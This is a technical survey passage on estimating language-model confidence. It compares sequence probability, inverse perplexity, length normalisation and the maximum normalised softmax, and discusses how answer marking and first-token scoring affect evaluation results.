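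They choose the zero-one rule, under which the penalty is 0 if the outcome is the single most likely answer and 1 if it is anything else. Call the most likely answer *y*\*. The model produces *y*\* with probability *P*(*y*\* | *x*), for a penalty of 0, and produces something else the rest of the time, for a penalty of 1. The expected penalty is

$$1 - P(y^* \mid x)$$

The uncertainty depends only on the sequence probability of the most likely answer, with no division by length. Finding that answer exactly would mean searching an enormous number of sequences, so Aichberger and colleagues approximate it with the greedy answer. They also take the negative logarithm, which doesn't change the ranking.

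The argument depends on several choices:

- **The scoring rule.** The more common logarithmic rule is also proper. It leads to entropy, the average negative log-probability over all the answers the model might give, which requires sampling. The theory allows either rule, and the main attraction of the zero-one rule is that one answer is enough. Neither rule calls for dividing by length.
- **The kind of uncertainty.** The full theory has a second term for doubt about whether the model's parameters are right. Aichberger and colleagues drop it because it is too hard to estimate. What remains is how variable the model's own answers are, so a falsehood that the model always repeats counts as certain.
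- **What counts as the same answer.** The rule treats two wordings of one fact as different outcomes.

The tests used six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and covered trivia, elementary mathematics and questions people had typed into Google. Each model answered once in a short phrase and once in a full sentence. The greedy answer's sequence probability, which needs no extra answers, had an average AUROC of 0.721. The best rival method scored about the same, 0.707, but needs ten extra answers, which it groups by meaning to measure how evenly they spread over the groups.

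They then repeated the test with the average log-probability, which ranks answers exactly as inverse perplexity does. Averaging lowered the AUROC in all 18 combinations of model, answer style and marking method. The table gives the means over the six models.

| Answers and marking | Sequence probability | Inverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Short phrases, marked by word overlap | 0.826 | 0.815 |
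| Short phrases, marked by a language model | 0.720 | 0.713 |
| Full sentences, marked by a language model | 0.617 | 0.547 |

Inverse perplexity averages 0.691 over all 18 combinations, below the best sampling method. The advantage of the single greedy answer therefore depends on not averaging over its tokens. Aichberger and colleagues attribute the lower score to easy tokens diluting improbable ones. This would also explain why the gap is small for short phrases, which have few easy tokens.

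In the same experiments, dividing by length inside two sampling-based measures raised the mean AUROC from 0.677 to 0.689 for one and from 0.690 to 0.703 for the other. So dividing by length isn't always harmful, even on these questions.

If the theory is right, getting closer to the most likely answer should also improve the score. This held on the trivia questions, where greedy answers gave much better scores than randomly sampled ones. Beam search, which tracks several partial answers to find a more probable one, was slightly better still. Across all the datasets, however, switching to beam search lowered the mean AUROC from 0.721 to 0.709. This drop is hard to interpret because the answers being marked also changed, and the best rival's mean AUROC also fell, to 0.700.

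### Long answers with many wordings

The "long" answers in these experiments were single sentences, and even for those the evidence is weaker. Sequence probability beat every sampling method with only three of the six models, and a mean AUROC of 0.617 is barely above the level that counts as a failure on Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale.

The zero-one rule seems unsuitable for paragraphs, because the chance that a model would write exactly the same paragraph again is close to zero whether or not the facts are right. The logarithm of that probability can still be used to rank paragraphs, but much of the ranking may reflect how many choices of wording the model made that don't affect the facts.

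Suppose a correct paragraph has 100 tokens. At 20 of them the model chose between two equally good words, each with probability 0.5, and the other tokens are certain. The paragraph's sequence probability is about one in a million. A second paragraph has 50 tokens, including 10 such choices and one wrong fact with probability 0.1. Its sequence probability is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher than that of the correct paragraph. Inverse perplexity ranks the two correctly, giving 0.87 to the correct paragraph and 0.83 to the wrong one, because the number of harmless choices grows in proportion to length and averaging over tokens cancels that growth.

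One can apply the zero-one rule to meanings instead of exact words. In the earlier example about the capital of France, the answer "Paris" had a sequence probability of 0.40, which gives an uncertainty of 0.60. The three correct wordings together had a probability of 0.988, so the uncertainty about the meaning is only 0.012. Aichberger and colleagues describe this version, but it requires sampling several answers and grouping them, and they leave open whether an approximation could need less computation. They also left paragraphs out of their tests, citing earlier work that split paragraphs into separate claims and turned each claim into a question. Splitting keeps each scored answer short, and their measure works best on short answers.

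### When length is real evidence

Dividing by length is most clearly harmful in mathematics. *TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests how well different scores separate right from wrong step-by-step solutions written by models. Its own method estimates uncertainty by slightly perturbing the model's weights, but the paper also tests plain log-probabilities, with and without division by length. It also tests length alone, treating shorter solutions as more likely to be correct. The table gives the AUROC on three sets of problems, of which GSM8K is the easiest and DeepScaleR the hardest.

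| Model and score | GSM8K | MATH500 | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, average log-probability | 0.690 | 0.554 | 0.538 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, summed log-probability | 0.737 | 0.794 | 0.826 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, length alone | 0.657 | 0.763 | 0.787 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, average log-probability | 0.722 | 0.554 | 0.528 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, summed log-probability | 0.800 | 0.814 | 0.846 |

On the two harder sets, the sum was a good score, but averaging made it little better than guessing. For the smaller model, counting tokens did almost as well as the sum, so much of the sum's success there probably comes from length, with the token probabilities adding a modest amount.

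Self-certainty, another score in the same test, measures how far the model's probabilities at each step are from being spread evenly over the vocabulary. It is never negative, so summing it over the tokens makes long solutions look confident. On MATH500, the summed version had an AUROC of 0.238 for the smaller model, far worse than guessing. Reversing the ranking would give 0.762, almost exactly what length alone achieves, so the sum is acting largely as a token count. Averaging over the tokens instead raised the AUROC to 0.712, so dividing by length improved this score even though it worsened the other one on the same solutions.

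Length predicts errors here when comparing solutions to different problems, because harder problems need more steps and each step can introduce an error. When a system chooses between several solutions to the same problem, the difficulty is fixed, so length should be less informative. Zhang and colleagues do divide their own uncertainty measure by length when they use it for that purpose.

Length is a poor predictor of errors when something other than difficulty determines it, such as the length of a sentence to be translated or an instruction to answer in full sentences. Even where length predicts errors, the relation may not last. If a developer changes the prompt to ask for shorter solutions, every sequence probability will rise, but the problems will be just as hard. Fitting length as a separate term, as Vashurin and colleagues do for arithmetic, at least shows how confidence depends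 on length and allows that relation to be re-estimated.

### Length bias in the marking of answers

Length can also affect the labels that researchers use to judge a score. Researchers often mark free-text answers with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and a reference. Its F1 version combines recall (the share of the reference's words in that sequence) with precision (the share of the answer's words in it).

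Suppose the reference answer is "Charles Darwin". The answer "Charles Darwin" has an F1 of 1. The answer "The author of The Origin of Species was Charles Darwin" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 2/10, so its F1 is 0.33. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the marking rule counts this correct sentence as wrong. Sequence probability also tends to be low for long answers, so it is credited with detecting an error that the answer doesn't contain.

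*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) applied 8 uncertainty methods to 4 models on 4 question-answering datasets, and marked the answers in 7 ways. Changing only the marking method changed which uncertainty method ranked best, and greatly shifted the relative positions of sequence probability and perplexity. Answer length alone was competitive when the marking used word overlap or the similarity of numerical text representations, but ranked last when a language model did the marking.

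Four people labelled each of 450 answers as a check on which marking method to trust. Language-model marking agreed best with the human labels, followed by the recall version of ROUGE-L, which does not penalise extra words.

Random marking errors would be much less of a problem. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that if a marker flips each label with probability *p*, an AUROC of *A* becomes *A*(1 − 2*p*) + *p*. With 10% of labels flipped, 0.80 becomes 0.74 and 0.70 becomes 0.66. Every method's AUROC moves towards 0.5, but the order of the methods stays the same. Errors that depend on length can change the order, because they help some methods and hurt others.

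Ielanskyi and colleagues also measured how much a researcher could exploit this by choosing the marking method that most favours a given score. The table compares the top-three rates from their ranking of 14 methods, mentioned earlier, with the rates under the most favourable marking method.

| Method | Average of several language-model markers | Most favourable marking |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44% |
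| Sequence probability of the greedy answer | 37.5% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |

Even with language-model marking, length alone reached the top three more often than perplexity did, whereas it came last in the tests by Santilli and colleagues. This difference suggests that the value of length varies between datasets and models, or that language-model markers have some length bias of their own. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend averaging results over several markers and adding tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer exactly.

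Biased marking probably does not explain the main results against averaging. Zhang and colleagues checked mathematical answers by numerical and symbolic equality, which does not depend on the length of the solution. In the experiments by Aichberger and colleagues, the advantage of sequence probability on short phrases shrank from 0.011 to 0.006 when a language model marked the answers instead of word overlap, as expected if word overlap had slightly favoured sequence probability. But its largest advantage, 0.070 on full sentences, was measured with language-model marking. Only one model marked those answers, so repeating the experiment with several would be a useful check.

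## What is the maximum normalised softmax, and what does it assume?

For a multiple-choice question *x* with *K* options, labelled *A*₁ to *A*ₖ, the maximum normalised softmax is

$$s(x) = \max_{k} \frac{P(A_k \mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(A_j \mid x)}$$

The probabilities are those of the next token after a prompt that lists the options and ends with something like "Answer:". The denominator is the option mass, the total probability of the listed labels before rescaling. If the model gives the letters A to D probabilities of 0.30, 0.15, 0.03 and 0.02, the option mass is 0.50.

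| Option | Raw label probability | Divided by the option mass |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The chosen answer is A, with a score of 0.60. The other half of the probability is on tokens like "The" or a line break, which would start the reply differently.

Applying the softmax to the *K* option logits alone gives the same normalised probabilities as computing the full softmax and renormalising over the options, because the softmax's total over the vocabulary is the same for every label and cancels.

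### Conditioning on the listed options

Dividing the probability of A by the option mass, which is the total probability of the four letters, gives the probability of A given that the next token is one of those letters. Here that is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. If you sampled from this model many times at temperature 1 and discarded every reply that did not start with one of the letters, about 60% of the remaining replies would start with A.

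The largest of *K* numbers that add up to 1 cannot be smaller than 1/*K*. The score is therefore at least 0.5 for a question with two options, 0.25 with four and 0.1 with ten. A score of 0.5 means that both options are equally probable on a two-option question, but usually that one option is well ahead on a ten-option question. This minimum also limits calibration. If a model gets only 15% of a group of four-option questions right, perhaps because they are built around popular misconceptions, its mean score on that group must be at least 10 percentage points too high.

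The score does not depend on how much probability is discarded. If all four letters in the example were a hundred times less probable, the score would still be 0.60, although the model would start only one reply in 200 with a letter. Ignoring the discarded probability may be harmless if the model was going to write "The answer is A", but it matters more if the model was going to object that none of the options is right.

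The same rescaling also works for free-text answers. Detommaso and colleagues ask a model whether a given answer is correct, then divide the probability of "True" by the total for "True" and "False". They take the share for "True" instead of the larger of the two shares, so this score can fall to 0.

### Changing the list of options

Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia, and a teacher replaces one of the wrong options, Paris, with Sydney. The probabilities below are invented.

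| | With Paris | With Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Perth | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Hobart | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Paris or Sydney | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Option mass | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Maximum normalised softmax | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Canberra is five times as probable as Perth in both versions, and the model gets both right. The score drops in the second version because Sydney gets more probability than Paris did. A lower score seems reasonable, since the second version is harder. But the score applies only to a choice from one particular list and shouldn't be read as confidence in the fact. A model that would write "Sydney" if asked without options might still pick Canberra with a high score from the list with Paris instead of Sydney.

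Here the new option also changed the prompt, so all the probabilities could change. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) do not show the model the list of options. They turn each candidate answer into a full statement, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", add up the token log-probabilities of each statement, and apply the softmax to the totals. Adding an option then changes only the denominator.

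For facts with 60 possible answers, Kissling and colleagues drew smaller sets of options of varying sizes. Mean confidence and accuracy both fell as the sets grew. In generative models with fewer than a billion parameters, confidence fell faster, which reduced the calibration error. For the larger Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy fell faster at first and the error rose before levelling off after 15 to 20 options. They conclude that robust confidence estimates need a fairly large number of wrong options. This advice is useful for designing a test of factual knowledge but less useful for a four-option exam, because good calibration on a 20-option version would not improve the four-option confidence scores.

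### The link with inverse perplexity

When the answer is a single letter, inverse perplexity averages over just one token. The exponential undoes the logarithm, so the result is the raw label probability:

$$\exp\big(\log P(A \mid x)\big) = P(A \mid x) = 0.30$$

The maximum normalised softmax is this number divided by the option mass, 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. This equation holds only if the software counts just the letter's token, without extra tokens such as an end marker. The option mass cannot exceed 1, so the normalised score is never lower than the raw one.

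The two scores can still rank questions differently. Suppose a second question has a raw label probability of 0.45 and an option mass of 0.90, so its normalised score is 0.50. The second question ranks higher by raw probability (0.45 against 0.30), but the first ranks higher by normalised score (0.60 against 0.50). If the option mass were the same for every question, the rankings would be identical.

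How much this matters depends on how large the option mass usually is. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) measured it for six models of the time in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. When the prompt listed lettered options and included one solved example, the option mass was close to 1 for all six. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, they also measured the effects of the question and the options separately. With no solved examples, showing the options without the question raised the average mass from 0% to 67%. Showing the question raised the mass by only about 3 percentage points, but raised accuracy by about 12. Option mass therefore seems to measure mostly whether the model is following the format, and is a poor guide to whether it has the right answer.

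Wiegreffe and colleagues also give a condition under which the missing mass cannot have changed the model's choice. In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, leaving 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be only 0.45. In general the choice is safe if

$$1 - \text{option mass} < P(\text{top option}) - P(\text{second option})$$

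The example with letters at 0.30 and 0.15 fails this test because the missing probability, 0.50, is larger than the gap, 0.15. With lettered options, the original GPT-3 davinci passed the test on 1% of MMLU questions without solved examples, 88% with one example and 98% with eight. When a question passes, the missing probability can't change which option is chosen, but it can still change the score. If the missing 0.10 belonged to "puddle", the correct score for "whirlpool bath" would be 0.55 instead of 0.61.

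The raw and normalised scores should be nearly the same for a model that reliably answers with just a letter. They differ more when the model has had little training in following instructions, or when the prompt allows an introductory phrase.

### Options scored as written-out text

Some tests score the text of each option instead of a letter. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two formats for this. In the "cloze" format, the prompt contains only the question, and the software computes the probability of each option's text as a continuation. In the hybrid format, the prompt also lists the options, without letters.

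The main reason to avoid letters is that weaker models cannot use them. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested a model with 7 billion parameters throughout its training. Its accuracy on lettered MMLU questions was no better than guessing until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, while the cloze format gave useful results much earlier. Strong models do better with letters. Llama 3 70B answered 93.7% of a set of school science questions correctly with letters and 69.0% with the cloze format.

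When options have several tokens, the length problem from free-text answers returns and can change which option scores highest. Suppose option X has 2 tokens and a total log-probability of −2, and option Y has 6 tokens and a total of −3. A softmax over the totals gives X the higher score, *e*⁻² / (*e*⁻² + *e*⁻³) = 0.73. A softmax over the averages per token gives Y the higher score, *e*⁻⁰·⁵ / (*e*⁻¹ + *e*⁻⁰·⁵) = 0.62. This second score is Y's inverse perplexity divided by the sum of both options' inverse perplexities.

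Two other normalisations are common. One divides the option's log-probability by its length in bytes or characters, which removes the dependence on the tokenizer, as *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) points out for bytes. The other subtracts the option's log-probability without the question, usually measured after a neutral prompt such as "Answer:", from its log-probability with the question. The table assumes that X has 8 bytes and a log-probability of −4 without the question, and that Y has 30 bytes and a log-probability of −7 without it.

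| Normalisation | X | Y | Choice and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −3 | X, 0.73 |
| Per token | −1 | −0.5 | Y, 0.62 |
| Per byte | −0.25 | −0.10 | Y, 0.54 |
| Relative to the option's prior probability | 2 | 4 | Y, 0.88 |

Researchers devised these normalisations to pick the right option, for which only the order of the values matters. A confidence score also depends on the differences between them. Dividing by a large number of bytes pushes all the values towards zero, much as a high temperature would, so the scores cluster near 1/*K* even when the model strongly favours one option. Qian and colleagues note that the rescaled numbers are the model's true probabilities only when there is no normalisation.

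The version relative to the prior can be interpreted as the probability each option would have if all the options had been equally likely before the question. By Bayes' rule, *P*(option | question) / *P*(option) equals *P*(question | option) / *P*(question), and *P*(question) is the same for every option, so rescaling removes it. This interpretation assumes that the model's probabilities obey Bayes' rule, which training doesn't guarantee. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that dividing by the prior also gives an artificially low score to an option that answers many different questions.

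Gu and colleagues compared the four normalisations on 15 models without instruction training, measuring length in characters instead of bytes. Dividing by characters gave the highest accuracy for all 15 on HellaSwag, where the model has to choose the most likely continuation of a passage. Adjusting for the prior was best for all 15 on OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions whose options often contain unusual phrases. In tests by Wiegreffe and colleagues, the prior adjustment always helped when the prompt did not show the options, but it generally lowered the accuracy of the strongest models.

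Length normalisation can also favour an answer just because it is longer. If "yes" and "no" both have a probability of 0.5, normalising by character count gives "yes" a score of 0.53, only because it has one more letter. Gu and colleagues leave such one-token answers unnormalised.

Those comparisons concern accuracy, but Kissling and colleagues also looked at calibration, across 29 models. They either added or averaged the token log-probabilities, over either the whole statement or the answer's tokens alone. Averaging gave lower calibration errors but significantly lower accuracy. Adding over the whole statement did best when accuracy and calibration were weighted equally.

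The lower calibration error from averaging is partly an artefact. Averaging over the whole statement kept every score from OPT-1.3B below 0.5, and low scores suit a model that is right only about 31% of the time. Kissling and colleagues found that averaging made calibration worse for accurate models. The words before the answer are identical in every statement, so their log-probabilities cancel when the options are compared by sum. In an average, these words still add to the token count, which shrinks the differences between options and compresses the scores further.

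Written-out options, unlike letters, can also have an option mass above 1 if one option is the beginning of another. Suppose the options include "George" and "George Washington", and the model writes "George" with probability 0.9 and then "Washington" with probability 0.95. The two options have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.855, which add up to 1.755 because the first already includes every reply that continues with "Washington". Wiegreffe and colleagues prove that the total stays at or below 1 if no option begins another, and they found at most 24 exceptions among 1,140 MMLU questions. Counting an end marker would also solve the problem, since a reply cannot both stop after "George" and continue.

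### Assumptions about the options and their labels

Reading the score as confidence in an answer assumes that exactly one listed option is right. If two are right, the model may split its probability between them, as it can with free-text answers. If none is right, the score still cannot fall below 1/*K*. A "none of the above" option might cover this case, but *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports that adding one lowered both accuracy and calibration.

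The model should also see the options before it answers. Kadavath and colleagues call this crucial because the model may otherwise split its probability among several wordings, only one of which matches the listed text. When the prompt lists the options and gives each a letter, each option has one expected reply. The researchers expect calibration to be easier in this format partly because each letter is a single token.

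A letter can correspond to several tokens. Most tokenizers treat "A" and "A" with a space before it as different tokens, and the model may give some probability to both. Suppose the bare letters A and B have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, and the versions with a space have 0.02 and 0.25. Software that reads only the bare letters will report A with a score of 0.75. If it first adds the two versions of each letter, the totals are 0.32 for A and 0.35 for B, so it will report B with a score of 0.52. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, add up such variants, including lower-case letters and letters followed by a full stop or bracket, before rescaling.

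Adding variants does not remove every effect of the space, because a space at the end of the prompt changes the tokens the model continues from, and so changes the probabilities themselves. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares two nearly identical prompts. One ends with a separate space token, and the software reads the probabilities of the bare letters. The other ends at the colon after "Answer", and the software reads the probabilities of the letters with a space attached. On MMLU, the second version gave higher accuracy for all 15 models and usually a lower ECE. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 63.9%, and the ECE fell from 0.026 to 0.005. On HellaSwag, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 72B rose by more than 11 percentage points. The second version is probably better because it matches how the tokenizer would normally split "Answer: A".

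Finally, the score assumes that the probability of a letter reflects the model's confidence in the option it labels, so that the probability of "B" can be interpreted as confidence in "George Washington". A model early in training, like the one Gu and colleagues followed, has not learned to connect letters with options, and even a capable model may favour a letter or a position for reasons unrelated to the content.

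### The margin and the entropy over options

The maximum normalised softmax uses only the largest of the rescaled probabilities. The margin is the largest minus the second largest. The entropy uses all of them:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Here *p*ₖ is the normalised probability of option *k*. Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability, and log *K* when all *K* options are equally likely. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) uses both the maximum probability and the entropy on questions with ten options. It divides the entropy by log *K* to compare tasks with different numbers of options. Subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence score.

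| Normalised option probabilities | Maximum | Margin | 1 − normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.60, 0.14, 0.13, 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 0.55, 0.45, 0, 0 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The first two rows have the same maximum. The second has a higher margin because no other option comes close to the top one, while the first has a higher entropy score because two options have most of the probability. In the third row, the top two options are almost equally likely, yet the entropy score is the best of the three because the other two options have almost no probability. Entropy is therefore a slightly odd measure of whether the chosen answer is right, though it does describe how few options remain likely. With only two options, all three measures rank questions in the same order.

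Kissling and colleagues found that the margin was better calibrated than the maximum. They measured calibration with a variant of the expected calibration error (ECE) that puts equal numbers of answers in each bin.

| Model | Calibration error, maximum | Calibration error, margin | Brier score, maximum | Brier score, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.299 | 0.153 | 0.241 | 0.186 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.193 | 0.117 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
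| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.114 | 0.047 | 0.155 | 0.146 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.077 | 0.046 | 0.133 | 0.134 |

The margin can never exceed the maximum, so it lowers every score. Because these models were overconfident, this probably explains much of the improvement. The margin would make a well-calibrated model's scores too low. On a two-option question with a calibrated score of 0.8, the margin is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, although such answers are right 80% of the time. The Brier scores fit this explanation, since the gain shrinks as the maximum becomes better calibrated and disappears for Gemma 7B.

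An alternative is the margin between the log-probabilities of the two most probable letters, used in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026). In this section's first example, the margin is log(0.30 / 0.15), or 0.69. The option mass cancels here too. The logarithm separates answers whose normalised scores all round to 1. For instance, a margin of 10 means that the chosen letter is about 22,000 times as probable as the next most probable letter.

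Many commercial services return only a few of the most probable tokens at each step, so some option letters may be missing. Bahuguna's provider returned five. If at least two option letters are returned, the margin is exact, because a missing letter can't be more probable than any token on the list. If only one is returned, the data give only a lower bound on the margin. Of 12,672 responses from a Qwen model, 12,344 had an exact margin and 261 had a lower bound.

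Calculating the maximum normalised softmax requires the probabilities of all the answer letters, but the same reasoning limits the error when some are missing. Suppose the five returned tokens include A at 0.90 and B at 0.04, and the least probable of the five has 0.005. C and D are missing, so each has a probability between 0 and 0.005. The total probability of the four letters is then between 0.94 and 0.95, and the score is between 0.947 and 0.957. The range is much wider when the returned letters have little probability. If A had 0.02, B had 0.01 and the least probable returned token still had 0.005, the score could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.67.

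## When do option probabilities misrepresent the model's answer?

Option probabilities can misrepresent a model's answer if some of the probability goes to wordings outside the list, or if the model would start its reply with something other than an option letter. A model may also favour a letter regardless of the option beside it, or divide probability badly among options it has processed correctly. Some of these failures change which option gets the highest probability, while others distort only the confidence score.

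### Competition between wordings

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle", but not "bathtub", which a model is much more likely to write. Any probability the model gives to "bathtub" doesn't count towards "whirlpool bath", although both express the right idea. An option with fewer synonyms, such as "puddle", may then have a higher probability than "whirlpool bath".

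Their correction is the adjustment for prior probability from the last section:

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* is an option and *x*<sub>domain</sub> is a short neutral prompt such as "the answer is:". The table applies the correction to invented probabilities.

| Option | After the question | After the neutral prompt | Ratio | Score before | Score after |
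|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whirlpool bath | 0.002 | 0.00001 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Puddle | 0.004 | 0.0001 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Cup | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Coffee cup | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The uncorrected probabilities favour "puddle". "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase, but the question makes it 200 times more likely, so it ranks first after the correction.

Wording strongly affected GPT-3's probabilities. As an explanation of why a bar closed, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30 AM" about −20. The first was therefore about 55 times as probable, although both explain the closing equally well.

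The correction raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33% to 58% on OpenbookQA, but lowered it from 74% to 63% on an easier set of science questions. Across eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, it gave the best or joint best accuracy on 62% to 87% of the datasets.

To test whether competition between wordings was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed a set of questions about causes and effects. They compared how probable each of two explanations made the same sentence, "the bar closed", rather than how probable the explanations themselves were. Every scoring method then had to give the same accuracy, because the methods differ only when the scored texts differ. The agreement therefore doesn't support their account, although they took it as evidence. A better test is whether plain probability became more accurate once the competition was gone. It did for four of the eight models,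 but it became less accurate for three, including the largest. The test is inconclusive because the reversed sentences were sometimes less natural, which may have hidden a benefit.

Wiegreffe and colleagues reply that competition often cannot have changed the model's choice, because the probability missing from the options is smaller than the gap between the top two. When the prompt listed the options and included two solved examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of instruction-trained models' choices on each of three datasets.

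They also found that higher option mass did not always go with higher accuracy. Across prompts with different formats and numbers of examples, the rank correlation between the two on MMLU was 1.00 for FLAN-T5 but −0.84 for OPT 30B. OPT was trained only to predict text, and it was most accurate when the prompt gave the question without the options, even though its option mass was lowest there. Listing the options can therefore reduce competition but still make a model less accurate for other reasons. So a gain in accuracy is poor evidence that competition has fallen, though this doesn't refute the idea of competition.

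Even when the missing probability can't change which option ranks first, it makes the score uncertain. Suppose the top option has probability *p* and all the options together have probability *m*. The top option's proper share is *p* if all the missing probability belongs to synonyms of the other options, and *p* + 1 − *m* if it all belongs to synonyms of the top option. This range is as wide as the missing probability, 1 − *m*.

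| Top option | Option mass | Maximum normalised softmax | Possible share after counting synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.80 |
| 0.006 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.006 to 0.996 |

Small recent models still put a good deal of probability outside the listed options. *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) reports an average option mass on lettered questions of 79% for Qwen3-0.6B and 73% for Qwen3-1.7B, both from 2025. The range for the larger model is therefore about 27 percentage points wide on average. With lettered options, though, the competitors are mostly other ways to start a reply, with few synonyms like "bathtub".

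### The first token and the written answer

Chat models often begin with "Sure" or "The answer is", or decline to answer. Software that reads only the first token's probabilities still picks the most probable option letter, which may not be the one the model goes on to write. Even when the first token is a letter, it may not be the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article.

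Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the most probable first letter with the written answer for six chat models, using a trained classifier to identify the option each reply had chosen. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, added Gemma 7B. Both studies instructed the models to give only a single letter on MMLU, with these results:

| Chat model | Mismatch | Accuracy from first token | Accuracy from written answer |
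|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

Models that follow the instruction well have little mismatch, and for them the choice of method hardly matters.

Refusals explain part of the mismatch, though a considerable part had nothing to do with them. On 414 survey questions about public issues, Llama 2 7B refused about half the time, and its mismatch rate reached 66%. It also refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios, so its written accuracy there was zero, even though the first-token method still recorded an answer to each question. A researcher who wants to know what the model has learned may prefer the first-token answers, but they are the wrong results for predicting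 what users will see.

Option probabilities are most misleading when the score comes from the first token but the correctness label comes from the written answer. If C has a first-token probability of 0.8 and the model then writes A, the 0.8 does not describe the answer being marked. Taking both the score and the label from the first token is at least consistent, but the score then measures confidence in a forced choice.

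Stricter instructions help somewhat. On the survey questions, telling the model to start with a single letter reduced mismatch for five of the six models in *My Answer is C*. But showing an example of the format introduced a new bias. For Llama 2 70B, the first token favoured C about 85% of the time when the example ended in "Answer: C", compared with 32% under the strict instruction. The written answers were more evenly spread across the options.

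Another remedy is to score the letter where it appears in the reply, as Plaut and colleagues did. Gemma usually starts with "Answer:", so its letter is the third token, and Llama 2 starts with a space. In *Look at the Text*, scoring the correct token made the choices based on probabilities slightly more stable when the prompt changed, but the written answers were still more stable. If the model explains itself before giving the letter, the score also depends on that explanation.

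The software can instead supply the start of the reply, such as "The answer is", so that a letter is the natural next token. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy on a related failure. They gave models a short note and a multiple-choice question that ended with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D. In the same prompt, they then asked how many of 100 readers with the same note would answer correctly, and allowed only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as a reply.

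When asked to forecast whether a reader would answer a quoted question correctly, Qwen3 models usually began by answering the question themselves. In one case, the letter A had a probability of almost 1, and the five numbers offered as forecasts had a total probability of about 5 in a trillion. Rescaling those five probabilities to sum to 1 still produced an ordinary-looking forecast. The forecasts of three Qwen3 models had an average AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing. When the software started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the average rose to 0.62. The median total probability of the five numbers also rose from below one half to above it for all nine models tested. The forecasts still had a slightly worse Brier score than a constant forecast of 0.5.

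A score can still be useful when option mass is low. Guo and colleagues also asked Qwen3 models whether their own answers to trivia questions were true. The models tended to reply with the labels "(A)" and "(B)", so the median combined probability of "True" and "False" was at most 5 in 100 million. The raw probability of "True" had an AUROC of 0.47, but dividing it by the combined probability of the two words raised the AUROC to 0.86. The same rescaling did not help with the forecasts. Checking option mass can therefore reveal a potential problem without any labelled answers, but finding out whether the score still works requires labels.

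Supplying the start of the reply can also fail to shift probability onto the valid options. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick a number from a range, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave valid numbers less than one ten-thousandth of the probability even when the start of its reply was supplied. Option mass is therefore worth measuring again after changing the prompt.

The mismatch rates in the table come from models released in 2023 and 2024, and newer chat models may well follow the format better. The Qwen3 experiments show that a related problem persists, but their prompts contained two competing instructions, so they don't give a mismatch rate for ordinary exam questions.

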